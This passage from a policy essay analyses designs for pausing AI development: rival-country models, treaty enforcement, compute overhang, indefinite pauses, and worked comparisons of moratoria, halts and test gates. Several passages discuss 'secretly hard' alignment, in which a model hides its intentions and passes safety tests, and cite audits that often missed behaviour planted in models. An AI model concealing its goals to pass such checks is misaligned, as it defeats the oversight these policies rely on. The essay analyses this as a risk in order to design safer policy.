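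In this model, either country's AI can cause a catastrophe, and the follower builds up safety knowledge half as fast as the leader does at full speed. Much depends on what happens once one country has AI that surpasses top experts. In Gan's main case, that country removes the danger from the other country's AI, perhaps by intervening. In his alternative, the other country continues until its AI also surpasses top experts.

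| What the countries do | Catastrophe if the winner ends the danger | Catastrophe if both countries finish |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | 80% | 99% |
| Leader pauses alone for 12 months, with safety research | 29% | 94% |
| Both pause for 24 months, with safety research | 7% | 79% |
| Leader keeps to a monthly risk ceiling, follower races | 97% | 99% |
| Leader does research with older models, follower races | 87% | 97% |

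A 12-month pause by both countries leaves a 27 percent risk in the main case, barely lower than the leader achieves by pausing alone. An agreement mostly helps by allowing a longer pause, since a leader on its own cannot wait more than 12 months without letting the follower overtake. If the winner can't end the danger, a one-sided pause hardly helps, and safety research in the other country matters far more. The 94 percent risk falls to 62 percent if the follower's safety research is as productive as the leader's, and to 47 percent if the follower instead adopts half of what the leader learns, which is a reason to share safety methods even with a competitor.

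The rules in the last two rows reduce risk only when the leader has no rival. Without a rival, the risk ceiling lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 65 percent, and the rule about older models lowers it to 68 percent. With a rival, both rules make the world less safe than an open race, because they slow the leader late, when its models are already dangerous, and the follower then catches up and has dangerous models too.

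An evidence-gated pause is hard to combine with a fixed lead over rivals because nobody knows beforehand how long the evidence will take. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that a safe system has a 1-in-20 chance of meeting the standard at each attempt, and that attempts come every three months. A country with a 12-month lead gets four attempts, and 81 percent of the time the lead runs out before the system passes. The government must then either drop the gate or fall behind. If it plans to drop the gate, its policy is in effect a 12-month pause that might end early, and its officials will feel more pressure each month to accept weak evidence.

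Losing the lead to a rival does the most damage if alignment is secretly hard. The rival sees the same reassuring test results, so it has no reason to stop and builds the dangerous system. If alignment is easy, the leader loses power and money, but a rival that uses the same methods would build a safe system.

A government can increase the time available for a pause before the pause begins. In Gan's main case, halving diffusion lengthens the pause the leader can take from 12 to 15.2 months and cuts the remaining risk from 29 to 18 percent. Anthropic's work on preventing theft doesn't improve a model's goals, but it could therefore give people who work on those goals more time. Cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter, as chip restrictions might, allows a pause of 13.5 months and leaves a 24 percent risk. Gan doesn't account for what such measures cost or whether they would work.

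The leader could also slow down without stopping. It stays ahead as long as it spends at least 0.86 percent of its computing power on capability research, but at that pace development takes almost four years, with the follower racing the whole time. The best slow path Gan tries spends 5 percent on capability research and 25 percent on safety. It leaves a 41 percent risk, which is higher than the risk with a complete 12-month halt.

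### How long an agreement between rivals would hold

PauseAI proposes to deal with rivals through a treaty, enforced by economic sanctions and, in extreme cases, military force. It argues that governments could detect large secret projects by tracking AI chip sales, and that the data centres are hard to hide. Bostrom expects a treaty to create new problems, as some parties cheat and others accuse them of cheating.

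Gan works out when two countries that could cheat would still keep a 36-month pause. In his example, each country values mutual restraint at 2.5, an open race at 1.0 and a successful secret advance at 3.2. If inspectors catch the cheat in time, the other country restarts and both return to the open race. Cheating stops being attractive once the chance of timely detection reaches 32 percent, because its expected value is then 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5, the same as restraint. That would deter a government that weighs these payoffs, but a government that cheated anyway would still succeed about two-thirds of the time.

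"In time" means before the cheat catches up, which takes 12 months at the start of the pause. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a secret project that starts later moves faster. One that starts after a year needs only 8.6 months to catch up, and one that starts after two years needs 5.7, although the visible gap between the countries hasn't changed. Inspectors therefore have to work faster and faster to keep the same 32 percent chance of uncovering one in time. At the start, they can take 31 months on average to uncover a secret project. By month 18.9 the average has to be down to 18 months, and inspecting that fast uses up everything each country gains from cooperating, so from then on both would rather race.

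The date moves a great deal with the assumptions:

| Change to the example | Last month in which both countries would keep the agreement |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | The agreement never starts |
| Both countries also commit to the same safety research | 25.5 |
| Computing power doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
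| Follower has as much computing power as the leader | The agreement never starts |

Gan says he has no evidence for the values he gives to survival and control, so the dates show what matters, not how long a real treaty would last. He also assumes that overtaking a paused rival is valuable in itself. In his simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the leader, but the leader still reaches the final milestone first after it restarts. A government that cared only about finishing first would therefore have less reason to cheat than in the example.

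The agreement also depends on how dangerous governments believe AI development to be. When Gan uses his own catastrophe figures, it holds only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Before month 6.1, a race would be so dangerous that the leader would rather keep waiting than restart, so its threat to restart doesn't deter its rival. When he lowers the risk of full-speed development from 75 to 25 percent, the threat becomes credible at once, but cooperation is worth so little that the agreement lasts only until month 0.1. If alignment is secretly hard, reassuring tests would lower both governments' estimates of the risk without lowering the risk itself, and the governments would be less willing to accept inspections.

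These objections apply most strongly to long moratoria. Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for a deal between the United States and China, includes a five-year pause from 2035 to 2040, and Scher and colleagues expect their proposed moratorium to last for decades. Such a treaty would have to limit the growth of computing power itself. In Gan's model, the catch-up time would stop shrinking if computing power stopped growing.

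### Computing power that builds up

Computing power that keeps growing during a pause also creates an overhang, a stock of unused computing power or methods that speeds up development once the pause ends. PauseAI quotes a calculation by the AI researcher Nora Belrose in which the computing power that a given sum buys doubles every two and a half years. After a ten-year pause, the same budget would buy 16 times as much, and after twenty years 256 times. Bostrom fears that progress after such a pause would be explosive, and that people would have had no chance to learn from living with weaker systems. Gan reports that the AI Futures Project gives a similar warning about international agreements.

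Yet in Gan's first paper, which models a single company, the same catch-up makes an early pause slightly safer. Suppose the company pauses for 12 months at the start and its research achieves nothing. Running the current model for another year adds 0.028 to the cumulative hazard. Computing power quadruples during the pause, which doubles the speed of capability research because Gan assumes that speed rises with the square root of computing power. When the company resumes, it initially moves twice as fast as it would have at the same capability level without the pause, and it is still about 35 percent faster at the end. It therefore covers the 18-month path in a little over 11 months. Because it spends less time running each of the more dangerous models, it avoids 0.201 of state hazard. Overall, the cumulative hazard falls by 0.173, which lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to about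 70.3 percent.

If the pause starts later, the saving stays about the same, but the company has a more dangerous model during the pause. The two effects cancel for a pause that starts at month 12.8, and any later pause raises the risk. Overhang therefore doesn't help a halt with a high capability trigger, which may start only when the models are already dangerous.

The 4.7 points depend on Gan's assumption that step hazard, the danger of moving to a stronger model, is proportional to speed. A company that moves twice as fast then faces twice the step hazard each month for half as many months, so the total stays the same. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2026), who distinguish risk that comes with time from risk that comes with progress, challenge this assumption. According to Gan, they argue that faster catch-up could add risk if hazard rises more than proportionally with speed.

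On Gan's numbers, the pause stops helping if doubling the speed multiplies the monthly step hazard by more than about three, rather than the two Gan assumes. If the hazard quadruples and the full-speed risk is still 75 percent, the pause raises the probability of catastrophe to about 78 percent. A factor of three or four doesn't seem far-fetched, because people need time to notice that a new model behaves strangely, find out why and decide what to do, and a company moving at double speed gives them half as much. The effect would probably be worst if alignment is secretly hard, since the warning signs come late and the company would rush past them.

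If safety research does work, catching up also leaves a company less time to learn before it reaches the most dangerous levels. The earlier estimate of a 15 percent risk after a 12-month safety pause assumes no catching up. In Gan's simulation of a company that resumes with its usual share of computing power, the risk is 20 percent, though that pause also starts a month and a half later. The pause rules can deal with this by limiting how fast the company advances after it restarts. The company can then put the computing power it saves into safety.

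If alignment is easy, overhang helps by bringing the benefits of advanced AI sooner after a pause. On Gan's figures, a 12-month pause delays the company's final milestone by only about five months. A speed limit would give up that recovered time, so like other precautions, it would delay the benefits unnecessarily if alignment is easy but be worthwhile if alignment is hard.

PauseAI would rather prevent the overhang, and also supports a pause on better chips and better methods. It concedes that limits on methods are harder to enforce, because software is harder to trace than hardware. According to Bostrom, if those limits fail for long enough, the pause might hold until ordinary consumer hardware can run a dangerous model, and nobody could then control the model's spread.

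### Pauses that nobody ends

In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, Barnett (2023) argued that a moratorium could become permanent. He estimated a 10 to 50 percent chance that society would delay advanced AI by more than ten years through restrictions with no predictable end. By advanced AI he meant systems that can cheaply do nearly all intellectual work.

Barnett sees three ways for this to happen. Governments could ban the technology outright, as many have banned human cloning. They could extend a pause they meant to be short. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany suspended nuclear power for three months, and the suspension became part of a plan to close all the country's nuclear plants. Finally, they could regulate so strictly that the effect is the same as a ban. It is legal to build nuclear plants in the United States, but capacity there has hardly changed since 1990.

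Barnett admits that there are historical examples on both sides. Scientists soon lifted their 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA research, which combines genes from different organisms. The 1958 moratorium on nuclear tests above ground turned into a treaty that still stands. Barnett counts the 2014 pause on gain-of-function research among those that ended quickly, although it lasted three years. He doesn't calculate his range from such cases, so it is best read as one informed person's judgment.

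He has two reasons to think a pause on AI would become indefinite, like the one on nuclear testing. A system that hides its intentions could pass any examination, so if the law requires proof of safety, developers might not be able to supply it for decades or even centuries. Overhang also makes people more reluctant to end a pause the longer it lasts, because they expect a bigger jump when it ends.

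Bostrom adds that a pause might never end because people generally put off unpleasant steps, like a swimmer who keeps deciding to enter the cold water in a minute. Even consistent decision-makers might delay forever if those in charge are always healthy enough to prefer waiting a few more decades and successors with the same preference replace them. He expects competition to prevent this in most cases, but worries about a single dominant actor or an international body with wide discretion.

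How likely a pause is to get stuck therefore depends on who imposes it. Bostrom distinguishes three forms.

| Form of pause | What ends it | How it could backfire |
|---|---|---|
| A leading company uses up its own lead | A competitor catches up | Few of the dangers below, but competition may leave little lead to use |
| A government imposes a moratorium | The government lifts it | Paperwork crowds out safety work; development moves abroad or into the military; leaders use AI to seize power; the halt outlasts its purpose |
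| Countries agree on a prohibition | The parties agree to lift it | Secret projects continue in the least cooperative states; enforcement becomes totalitarian; the world gives up advanced AI for good |

Bostrom likes the first form best because it is self-limiting. For the second, he thinks it matters whether officials adopt the moratorium for practical reasons or a mass movement forces it through, since a movement could make the idea of superintelligence shameful. He thinks a rule that permits development once systems meet safety standards is better in theory than a ban, but doubts that anyone could write the standards precisely enough. If the third form covers everyone, it avoids an arms race between militaries but leaves no place where development could continue. He sees more promise in a short pause between two evenly matched countries, with inspectors who check that the biggest data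 centres are idle.

Bostrom thinks even campaigning for a pause carries dangers. It could draw governments' attention to AI's strategic value and so intensify the race to develop it. Some campaigners could turn violent, and AI companies could band together defensively and sideline their own safety researchers.

Within weeks, OpenAI restarted most of the work it had paused in August 2026, and Anthropic's delay had a planned date. Neither case is much evidence about Barnett's worry, because both are pauses of the first form.

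### What enforcement would take

A long prohibition would need strong enforcement everywhere. Barnett compares AI with tax havens, which survive even though most governments want to close them, because a country gains so much by refusing to go along. Advanced AI would offer a far larger reward and get steadily cheaper to build. He notes that human-level AI might eventually need only about 10²⁴ operations of training, which cost around $1 million in 2023. Both treaty texts described earlier still allow training below that amount. Barnett tentatively concludes that holding back AI for more than a few decades would probably require a worldwide police state, and that the habits of distrust it created could last long after the pause.

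In the discussion under his essay, one supporter of a moratorium agreed that a very long pause might need such a state but thought that governments would give up the pause first. On this view, pushing for a pause barely raises the risk of tyranny, and most of the benefit comes from pauses that do end. Barnett answered that tyranny is not a remote danger, since about a quarter of humanity already lives under closed autocracies. But that doesn't show that countries would accept tyranny in order to stop AI. And if governments would abandon the pause rather than enforce it, as the supporter expects, it can't protect anyone for the decades that a hard alignment problem might take to solve.

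Another supporter objected that safety research would continue under a moratorium, and that regulators could release particular kinds of AI as experts found them safe, much as a ban on nuclear tests still allows laboratory work. This supporter wanted permanent restrictions only on systems that nobody had shown to be safe, and argued that governments must build the means to stop AI before they need it. Barnett would accept permanent rules against dangerous systems if anyone knew how to write them. By then they disagreed mainly about whether superhuman AI is unsafe by default, which is the question that a pause is supposed to give researchers time to answer.

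### How the exit condition changes the risk

PauseAI guards against a permanent ban mainly by saying clearly when development should resume. But one of its two conditions for resuming is that AI must be provably safe. Barnett doubts anyone can provide such proof, and if nobody can, stating the condition won't prevent a permanent pause.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that researchers have a 20 percent chance each year of meeting the condition. The chance that the pause lasts more than ten years is then 0.8¹⁰, or 11 percent. Now suppose that two governments also have to approve, and that each independently does so half the time. The yearly chance of ending the pause falls to 5 percent, and the chance that it lasts more than ten years rises to 60 percent. MIRI's council of the United States and China would work similarly, because it can act only by unanimous consent.

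If alignment is easy, even a small chance that a pause becomes permanent does more expected harm than the planned delay. On Bostrom's figures, the average person loses about 34 expected years of life if a one-year pause ends on time, and about 1,360 if it becomes permanent. With a 10 percent chance of permanence, the expected loss is about 166 years, nearly five times the loss from the planned delay alone. Barnett points out that a permanent pause is also bad on an impersonal view, because people who want humanity to have a long and rich future would have helped to close off most of it. However, if alignment is secretly hard and research cannot fix it, a pause that never ends may be the only kind that works.

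A two-year pause that lapses unless both sides renew it is much less likely to become permanent than the *If Anyone Builds It* treaty, which continues until the parties change it. The German case shows, though, that governments can still extend a halt they meant to be short. A pause with a time limit is also the design most likely to end too early if alignment is secretly hard, because good test results would give governments no reason to renew it.

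Renewal could depend on how well the tests work. The pause would continue until blind audits showed that the tests catch a stated share of deliberately altered models, but after a final date the parties would have to vote for any further extension. Researchers could produce a first result within months, without having to prove that any system is safe. If the audits showed that the tests are poor, governments would at least have a reason to renew the pause that did not depend on trusting the tests.

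## Comparing the designs without knowing which world is real

A government has to choose a pause rule before it knows how hard alignment is. It can still compare rules by working out how each would turn out if alignment is easy and if it is secretly hard, then weighting the results by how likely it thinks each case is. A small example with illustrative numbers shows how this works. It leaves out rivals, unused computing power and pauses that never end.

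### Four designs in two worlds

Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that alignment is secretly hard and a 70 percent chance that it is easy. If developers launched advanced AI today, the risk of catastrophe would be 2 percent in the easy world and 60 percent in the secretly hard one. The value of a design is the chance of reaching a good outcome,

e^(−*mt*) · (1 − *p*),

where *t* is the wait in years, *p* is the launch risk at the end of it, and *m* is the yearly death rate before the launch. With Bostrom's death rate, *m* is 0.025, and the value is the chance that an average person alive today lives to see the launch and survives it.

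The government is choosing among four designs:

- no pause;
- a five-year moratorium that starts early, during which research halves the risk in the secretly hard world, from 60 to 30 percent;
- a two-year halt that starts when a model reaches a dangerous capability, with the same halving;
- a gate, which tests the model at that point and imposes the two-year halt only if it fails.

The moratorium takes longer to halve the risk because researchers have only weaker models to study. Research does not change the 2 percent risk in the easy world. Safe systems pass the gate's test 90 percent of the time. A system that fails waits only two years, so the gate is milder than the hold-until-safe rules described earlier.

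The two-year halt multiplies everyone's chances by e^(−0.05), or 0.951. That gives 0.951 × 0.98 = 0.932 if alignment is easy and 0.951 × 0.70 = 0.666 if it is secretly hard. The weighted average is 0.7 × 0.932 + 0.3 × 0.666 = 0.852. For the gate, suppose first that secretly hard systems pass 20 percent of the time. If alignment is secretly hard, 20 percent of launches go ahead at once with a 0.40 chance of success and the rest wait, so the value is 0.2 × 0.40 + 0.8 × 0.666 = 0.613.

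| Design | Value if easy | Value if secretly hard | Average at *m* = 0.025 | Average at *m* = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pause | 0.980 | 0.400 | 0.806 | 0.806 |
| Five-year moratorium | 0.865 | 0.618 | 0.791 | 0.892 |
| Two-year halt | 0.932 | 0.666 | 0.852 | 0.894 |
| Gate, secretly hard systems pass 20% | 0.975 | 0.613 | 0.866 | 0.878 |
| Gate, secretly hard systems pass 90% | 0.975 | 0.427 | 0.811 | 0.815 |

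The two columns of values by world use *m* = 0.025. At that rate, the gate with the better test ranks first, and the moratorium does worse than no pause. Twelve percent of people miss the launch because of the moratorium's five-year delay, and the halt achieves the same research result in two years.

The last column replaces the death rate with 0.1 percent a year, the earlier figure for the chance that war or an engineered pandemic ends humanity. The value is then the chance that humanity survives, which is closer to what matters on an impersonal view. Delay itself barely lowers this chance. The halt ranks first, with the moratorium a close second. The gate ranks below both because it sometimes releases a dangerous system to avoid a delay that hardly matters.

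With the weaker test, secretly hard systems pass as often as safe ones, so the gate is equivalent to choosing at random, with a 90 percent chance of no pause and a 10 percent chance of a halt. Its average of 0.811 is the weighted average of 0.806 for no pause and 0.852 for a halt. A government that adopted this gate might overestimate how much of a safety policy it had.

### How good the test has to be

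The gate improves on the halt in one case, when a safe system passes and avoids the delay. It does worse when a dangerous system passes. At *m* = 0.025, each safe system that passes gains 0.980 − 0.932, or 0.048, and each dangerous system that passes loses 0.666 − 0.400, or 0.266. If *h* is the pass rate of secretly hard systems, the gate has the higher average only if

0.3 · *h* · 0.266 < 0.7 · 0.9 · 0.048,

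which holds for *h* below about 38 percent. At *m* = 0.001, avoiding the delay gains only 0.002 and releasing a dangerous system loses 0.299, so *h* has to be below about 1.4 percent.

The audits of altered models described earlier do not meet the first limit. The best tool that Sheshadri and colleagues tried missed the planted behaviour in 42 percent of runs, and the other audits missed it more often. If secretly hard systems passed 42 percent of the time, the gate would average 0.849, slightly below the halt's average. This comparison is rough, because systems with natural faults could be easier or harder to catch than the altered ones. But it suggests that a gate built on current audits would be no better than a plain two-year halt, even for someone who thinks delay is very harmful.

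No existing test comes close to 1.4 percent. At least with these numbers, someone who cares mainly about humanity's survival should therefore prefer the halt to the gate until testing improves enormously.

The limit also depends on how often safe systems pass. If the test wrongly failed half of them, the gate would prevent less delay and the 38 percent limit would drop to 21 percent.

The ranking changes between the two values of *m*, which are far apart. When secretly hard systems pass 20 percent of the time, the gate beats the halt if *m* is above about 1.4 percent a year. The actual worldwide death rate is lower, at about 0.75 percent, and at that rate the halt averages 0.883 and the gate 0.874. A reader who counts the deaths that would occur during a two-year wait can therefore prefer the halt without adopting the impersonal view.

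### Changing the odds and the research

The 30 percent probability that alignment is secretly hard is only a guess. The next table varies just that probability, still using the better test and an *m* of 0.025.

| Chance of "secretly hard" | No pause | Moratorium | Halt | Gate | The gate beats the halt if secretly hard systems pass less than |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.951 | 0.852 | 0.919 | 0.957 | Any rate |
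| 10% | 0.922 | 0.840 | 0.906 | 0.939 | Any rate |
| 30% | 0.806 | 0.791 | 0.852 | 0.866 | 38% |
| 50% | 0.690 | 0.741 | 0.799 | 0.794 | 16% |
| 70% | 0.574 | 0.692 | 0.746 | 0.721 | 7% |

The halt does better than no pause once the chance of a secretly hard world exceeds 15 percent. The threshold is 35 percent for the moratorium and only about 2 percent for the gate, which rarely delays a safe system. The gate also does better than the halt until the chance reaches 45 percent. Two people who put the chance at 10 and 40 percent could therefore still agree on the gate, provided they trusted the test.

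At *m* = 0.001, the halt beats no pause if the chance that alignment is secretly hard is above 0.7 percent, and it beats the gate if that chance is above 2.9 percent. Someone who gives delay this little weight can therefore favor a halt even if they think alignment is very likely easy.

The assumption that research halves the risk matters as much as the starting odds. If two years of research lowered the risk in the secretly hard world only from 60 to 54 percent, the halt would average 0.784, below the 0.806 for no pause. For the halt to beat no pause at *m* = 0.025, research must remove at least 23 percent of the risk, bringing it down to about 46 percent. The gate would still average 0.812 with the weaker research, because it mostly delays dangerous systems and so wastes less time. If research did not lower the risk at all, no pause would come first, with the gate second at 0.798.

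Better research helps the halt more than the gate. If research cut the risk to 15 percent, the halt would average 0.895 and the gate 0.901. The limit on the pass rate would fall from 38 to 25 percent, because releasing a dangerous system by mistake is a greater loss when two years of work would have made it fairly safe.

The moratorium's low score depends on the assumption that early research is slow. Suppose instead that research halves the risk every two years, regardless of when it takes place. Five years of research would then cut the risk from 60 percent to about 11 percent. At *m* = 0.025 the moratorium would average 0.842, still below the halt, but at *m* = 0.001 it would average 0.949 and lead by a wide margin. So the moratorium is a sensible choice for someone who thinks delay does little harm and also expects research on today's models to carry over to later ones. Scher and colleagues,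 who would accept a pause of decades, plausibly hold the first view. People who opposed a pause in 2023 rejected the second.

### Choosing by largest regret

An average requires a probability for each world, and governments negotiating a treaty may never agree on one. They could instead compare each design with the best available design in the same world, call the shortfall its regret, and choose the design whose largest regret is smallest. At *m* = 0.025, the best design is no pause if alignment is easy and the halt if it is secretly hard.

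| Design | Regret if easy | Regret if secretly hard | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pause | 0 | 0.266 | 0.266 |
| Five-year moratorium | 0.115 | 0.048 | 0.115 |
| Two-year halt | 0.048 | 0 | 0.048 |
| Gate, secretly hard systems pass 20% | 0.005 | 0.053 | 0.053 |
| Gate, secretly hard systems pass 90% | 0.005 | 0.239 | 0.239 |

The ranking changes in two places. The halt narrowly overtakes the gate with the better test, and the moratorium overtakes the no-pause option. The gate wins on this rule only if secretly hard systems pass its test less than 18 percent of the time, compared with 38 percent to win on the average. At *m* = 0.001 the ranking stays the same, because the halt was already first and the moratorium second. Adding a world where alignment is secretly hard and research achieves nothing does not change the choice either. The halt's regret there is only 0.02, because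 waiting two years loses little when the launch would probably fail anyway.

The rule ignores how likely each world is, so following it can lead to very poor choices. A government that followed it would choose the halt even if it were 99 percent sure alignment was easy, giving up about 4.5 percentage points of survival chance on average to guard against a 1 percent possibility. The rule is most useful when nobody can defend a probability, or when the parties hold very different ones. AI policy is arguably in that position, because published risk estimates vary so widely. A regulator with good evidence that alignment is unlikely to be secretly hard would do better to use the average.

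Gan applies a stricter standard to a different unknown, the productivity of research. In his model, a promise counts as a guarantee only if it holds at every level of productivity that the regulator cannot rule out. In the example, the halt does better than no pause only if research removes at least 23 percent of the risk, so a regulator that cannot rule out a figure of 10 percent cannot guarantee that the halt is better. Better measurement can help the regulator rule out low productivity and so guarantee more. But a regulator with little evidence can guarantee almost nothing, and it still has to choose a rule.

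### Ranking strategies one world at a time

*Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* (SammyDMartin, Bullock and Katzke, 2024), the best-known attempt to match policies to alignment difficulty, takes neither approach. It compares three strategies to find which is preferable at each combination of difficulty and timeline, where the timeline is the number of years until AI can fully replace a human remote worker.

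Cooperative development keeps several developers working under national and international rules, and aims to build defensive technology before dangerous AI spreads. Strategic advantage has the United States or a group of allies take control of its AI companies and race to build aligned AI first. A global moratorium stops development everywhere above a certain capability level. The difficulty scale runs from alignment that current techniques can achieve to alignment that needs fundamentally new approaches or is impossible.

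| Difficulty | Under 5 years | 5 to 20 years | Over 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Strategic advantage, or a moratorium if the time is extremely short | Cooperative development | Cooperative development |
| Moderate | Strategic advantage or a moratorium | Cooperative development with stricter oversight, or strategic advantage | Cooperative development |
| Very hard | Moratorium | Moratorium, especially under 10 years | Cooperative development |

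If alignment is very hard, a race is pointless because whoever wins it builds an uncontrollable system. SammyDMartin and colleagues see misuse as the greater worry if alignment is easy and time is short, and in that case a single strong project can keep dangerous systems out of circulation. If time is extremely short, they favour a moratorium even if alignment is easy, because society would have had no chance to prepare for misuse. With decades to spare, ordinary regulation has time to work, and a new kind of AI might make the problem easier.

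The chart assumes that all three strategies are feasible and that the reader starts out indifferent between them. The paper rates cooperative development as the easiest to bring about in practice and a moratorium as the hardest. It also warns that a failed moratorium could be worse than none. If a moratorium slows the most careful developers most, it weakens the projects that might have built defences and lets a less careful developer finish first.

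A reader of the essay objected that each cell of the chart assumes the difficulty of alignment is known. The reader argued that misalignment would do so much more harm than an unnecessary moratorium that cooperative development is better only if alignment is extremely likely to be easy, or if a moratorium has a reasonable chance of preventing safe AI forever. One of the essay's writers agreed that the rankings were conditional on difficulty, and said that weighting them by probability would probably favour a moratorium more strongly. The writer added that a half-successful moratorium is the worst outcome if alignment is feasible, so pushing for a moratorium is not automatically the cautious choice.

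The objection is right, and the worked example shows how large the mistake can be. If there is an 80 percent chance that alignment is easy, the halt averages 0.879 and no pause averages 0.864. Someone who looked only at the easy row would choose no pause, since it is the best design in that world. The halt has the higher average because the gap between the two designs is more than five times as large in the hard world, which outweighs that world's lower probability.

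The reply also has merit. Suppose the halt at the original odds sometimes fails, so that a rival launches after two years with none of the safety research. If the rival is as careful as the original developer would have been, the halt beats no pause as long as it fails less than 54 percent of the time. If the rival's launch risk is 10 percent in the easy world and 80 percent in the hard one, that threshold drops to 24 percent. These rates are invented, but they show that a fairly unreliable halt can be worth trying, and that whether it is depends on who launches when it fails.

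### The value of keeping a choice open

The *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* also compares how easily a country could switch strategies. A country pursuing cooperative development can switch to either of the others. Strategic advantage is hard to reverse because an arms race destroys the trust that cooperation needs. A moratorium could give way to cooperative development, although faster chips might make the restart abrupt. The essay treats the flexibility of cooperative development as a reason to start with it.

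Economists have a precise version of this idea. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) considered whether to develop wild land when the value of preserving it is uncertain. Development is irreversible, but preserved land can still be developed later. If better information will arrive, preservation has an extra value that an ordinary comparison of expected benefits misses, even for a decision-maker who isn't averse to risk. This is usually called quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It requires uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn.

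A launch of superintelligence fits the first two conditions well. Whether it fits the third depends on what happens during the pause, as a variation on the worked example shows. Suppose that *m* = 0.025 and that secretly hard systems pass the test either 20 or 90 percent of the time, with equal probability, but nobody knows which. A government that commits to the gate averages 0.839, and one that commits to the halt averages 0.852. A third government starts the halt and spends six months measuring the test's accuracy on altered models. If the test is good, the government lets any system that passes it launch immediately. If the test is poor, the government completes the two-year halt. This approach averages 0.855, even if the six months of research make no system safer.

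The extra 0.003 is the quasi-option value of starting with a halt. A government gets it only by halting first, because one that began with the gate might already have launched a dangerous system by the time it learned that the test was poor. At *m* = 0.001 the halt beats the gate whichever kind of test it turns out to be, so the measurement would never change the decision and the extra value is zero.

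Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed the information would arrive with time, whether or not anyone developed the land. Someone who can learn about a mineral deposit only by digging gains no information by leaving the land alone. Opponents of a pause in 2023 made a similar argument about stronger AI models. Whether a pause has option value therefore depends on what researchers can discover from the models they already have. A pause that is hard to end has less option value because it also closes off choices.

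### Adopting a technology while learning its harms

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) applies this reasoning to a whole economy. Every sector starts with an old technology and can switch to a new one that makes output grow faster. The new technology may turn out to be disastrous, in which case each sector that uses it suffers damage and, with some probability, cannot switch back. The damage is proportional to the technology's capability, since a system that writes more convincing text also writes more convincing disinformation.

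Society learns by waiting to see whether the disaster happens. Let μ be the estimated probability that it will, and λ the rate at which it would strike if it is coming. After *t* years without a disaster, the odds, μ / (1 − μ), are multiplied by e^(−λ*t*). If μ starts at 30 percent and λ is 20 percent a year, μ falls to about 14 percent after five years without a disaster. A sector should switch once its immediate gain exceeds the expected loss from getting stuck, so the least dangerous sectors switch first and the others follow as confidence grows. In the usual case, adoption starts slowly and speeds up only when a disaster has become unlikely.

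Counterintuitively, if damages are large, a technology that grows faster should often spread more slowly. Suppose the new technology produces 20 percent more than the old one, whose output grows by 2 percent a year. Damage after a disaster would be twice the new technology's output, half of the sectors would be stuck, λ is again 20 percent, and people discount the future at 5 percent a year. If the new technology grows by 3 percent a year, a sector should adopt it when μ falls below 2.1 percent. If it grows by 4 percent, the threshold drops to 1.3 percent. Faster growth makes the damage grow faster too, and it moves more of the benefit into the distant future, where a short delay makes little difference.

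Bostrom finds the opposite, that larger benefits justify an earlier launch, largely because people in his model die while they wait. The household in Acemoglu and Lensman's model lives forever and loses only a little output by waiting. Both results can be right because delaying life extension does far more harm than delaying wealth.

Acemoglu and Lensman conclude that companies adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. Taxes set separately for each sector would correct this. If that is impractical, a regulator could ban the technology in the most dangerous sectors until the risk is low enough. This narrow pause would let a country use AI for customer service, for example, while keeping it out of power grids. Such a pause suits misuse and accidents better than loss of control, which could begin inside the company that trains the AI, before any sector adopts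 it. Acemoglu and Lensman ask readers to treat their conclusions with caution, since they depend on the assumptions of their economic model.

For hidden difficulty, the most important assumption is that λ is constant. This makes a quiet year equally strong evidence that alignment is easy at every stage. But if alignment is secretly hard, a catastrophe is very unlikely until a late stage, whatever the models' goals. With a λ of 1 percent a year for today's systems, five quiet years would lower a 30 percent estimate that alignment is hard only to 29 percent. A regulator that used the higher rate would relax its rules because of quiet years that would be likely whether alignment was easy or hard.

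### Speed limits that move with the evidence

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns at the same rate however widely it uses the technology. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) drops this assumption. In its model, a company learns both by scaling the technology up, which is irreversible, and by waiting, which postpones the benefits. New evidence can also change the meaning of old evidence, as it would if researchers discovered that a model had detected that it was being tested last year.

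The company knows at least as much as the regulator and is more willing to gamble, because it receives more of the gains or suffers less of the harm. Suppose a project brings society a gain of 10 if it is safe and a loss of 10 if it is dangerous, and the company receives the whole gain but bears only half the loss. Society should stop the project once the chance of danger exceeds 50 percent, but the company will stop only once it exceeds 67 percent.

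The regulator does not know what the company has learned or how much risk it is willing to take, so it looks for the rule with the best worst-case result. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that an adaptive speed limit achieves this. The regulator works out how fast it would expand the technology if it were in charge, using only its own information. It makes that path a ceiling and revises the ceiling as evidence arrives. The company may do as it likes below the ceiling without paying a tax, but may not go above it.

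The proof has two parts. First, in the worst case the company knows nothing that the regulator doesn't, and then no rule can do better than the regulator's own best path. Second, the ceiling never does worse than that path. If the company goes more slowly than the ceiling allows, it must have a reason to hold back, and because it accepts more risk than society would, any reason strong enough to stop it is also strong enough for society. In the numerical example, a company that stops has concluded that the chance of danger is above 67 percent, well past the point where society would want it to stop.

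If the technology has finitely many levels, then among the rules with this guarantee, the speed limit is also the only one the regulator would never want to replace partway through. This property, called time-consistency, matters because rule-makers can change their minds, as Anthropic and OpenAI did about their own pause rules. However, the theorem applies only to a regulator that keeps pursuing society's interests, not to one that gives in to lobbying or to a company that regulates itself.

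The pause designs are all speed limits, and they differ in how the ceiling on the technology changes over time. A moratorium keeps the ceiling flat for a fixed time. A capability-triggered halt lets the technology rise to a chosen level and then holds it there, and a gate raises the ceiling when a system passes its test. Koh and Sanguanmoo's result supports a ceiling that can respond to any useful evidence over one that depends on a date or a single test. They also extend the model to cover safety research by letting a dangerous technology become safe over time, more slowly when it is already at a large scale. The best ceiling then takes into account both the time that research needs and what the regulator might learn.

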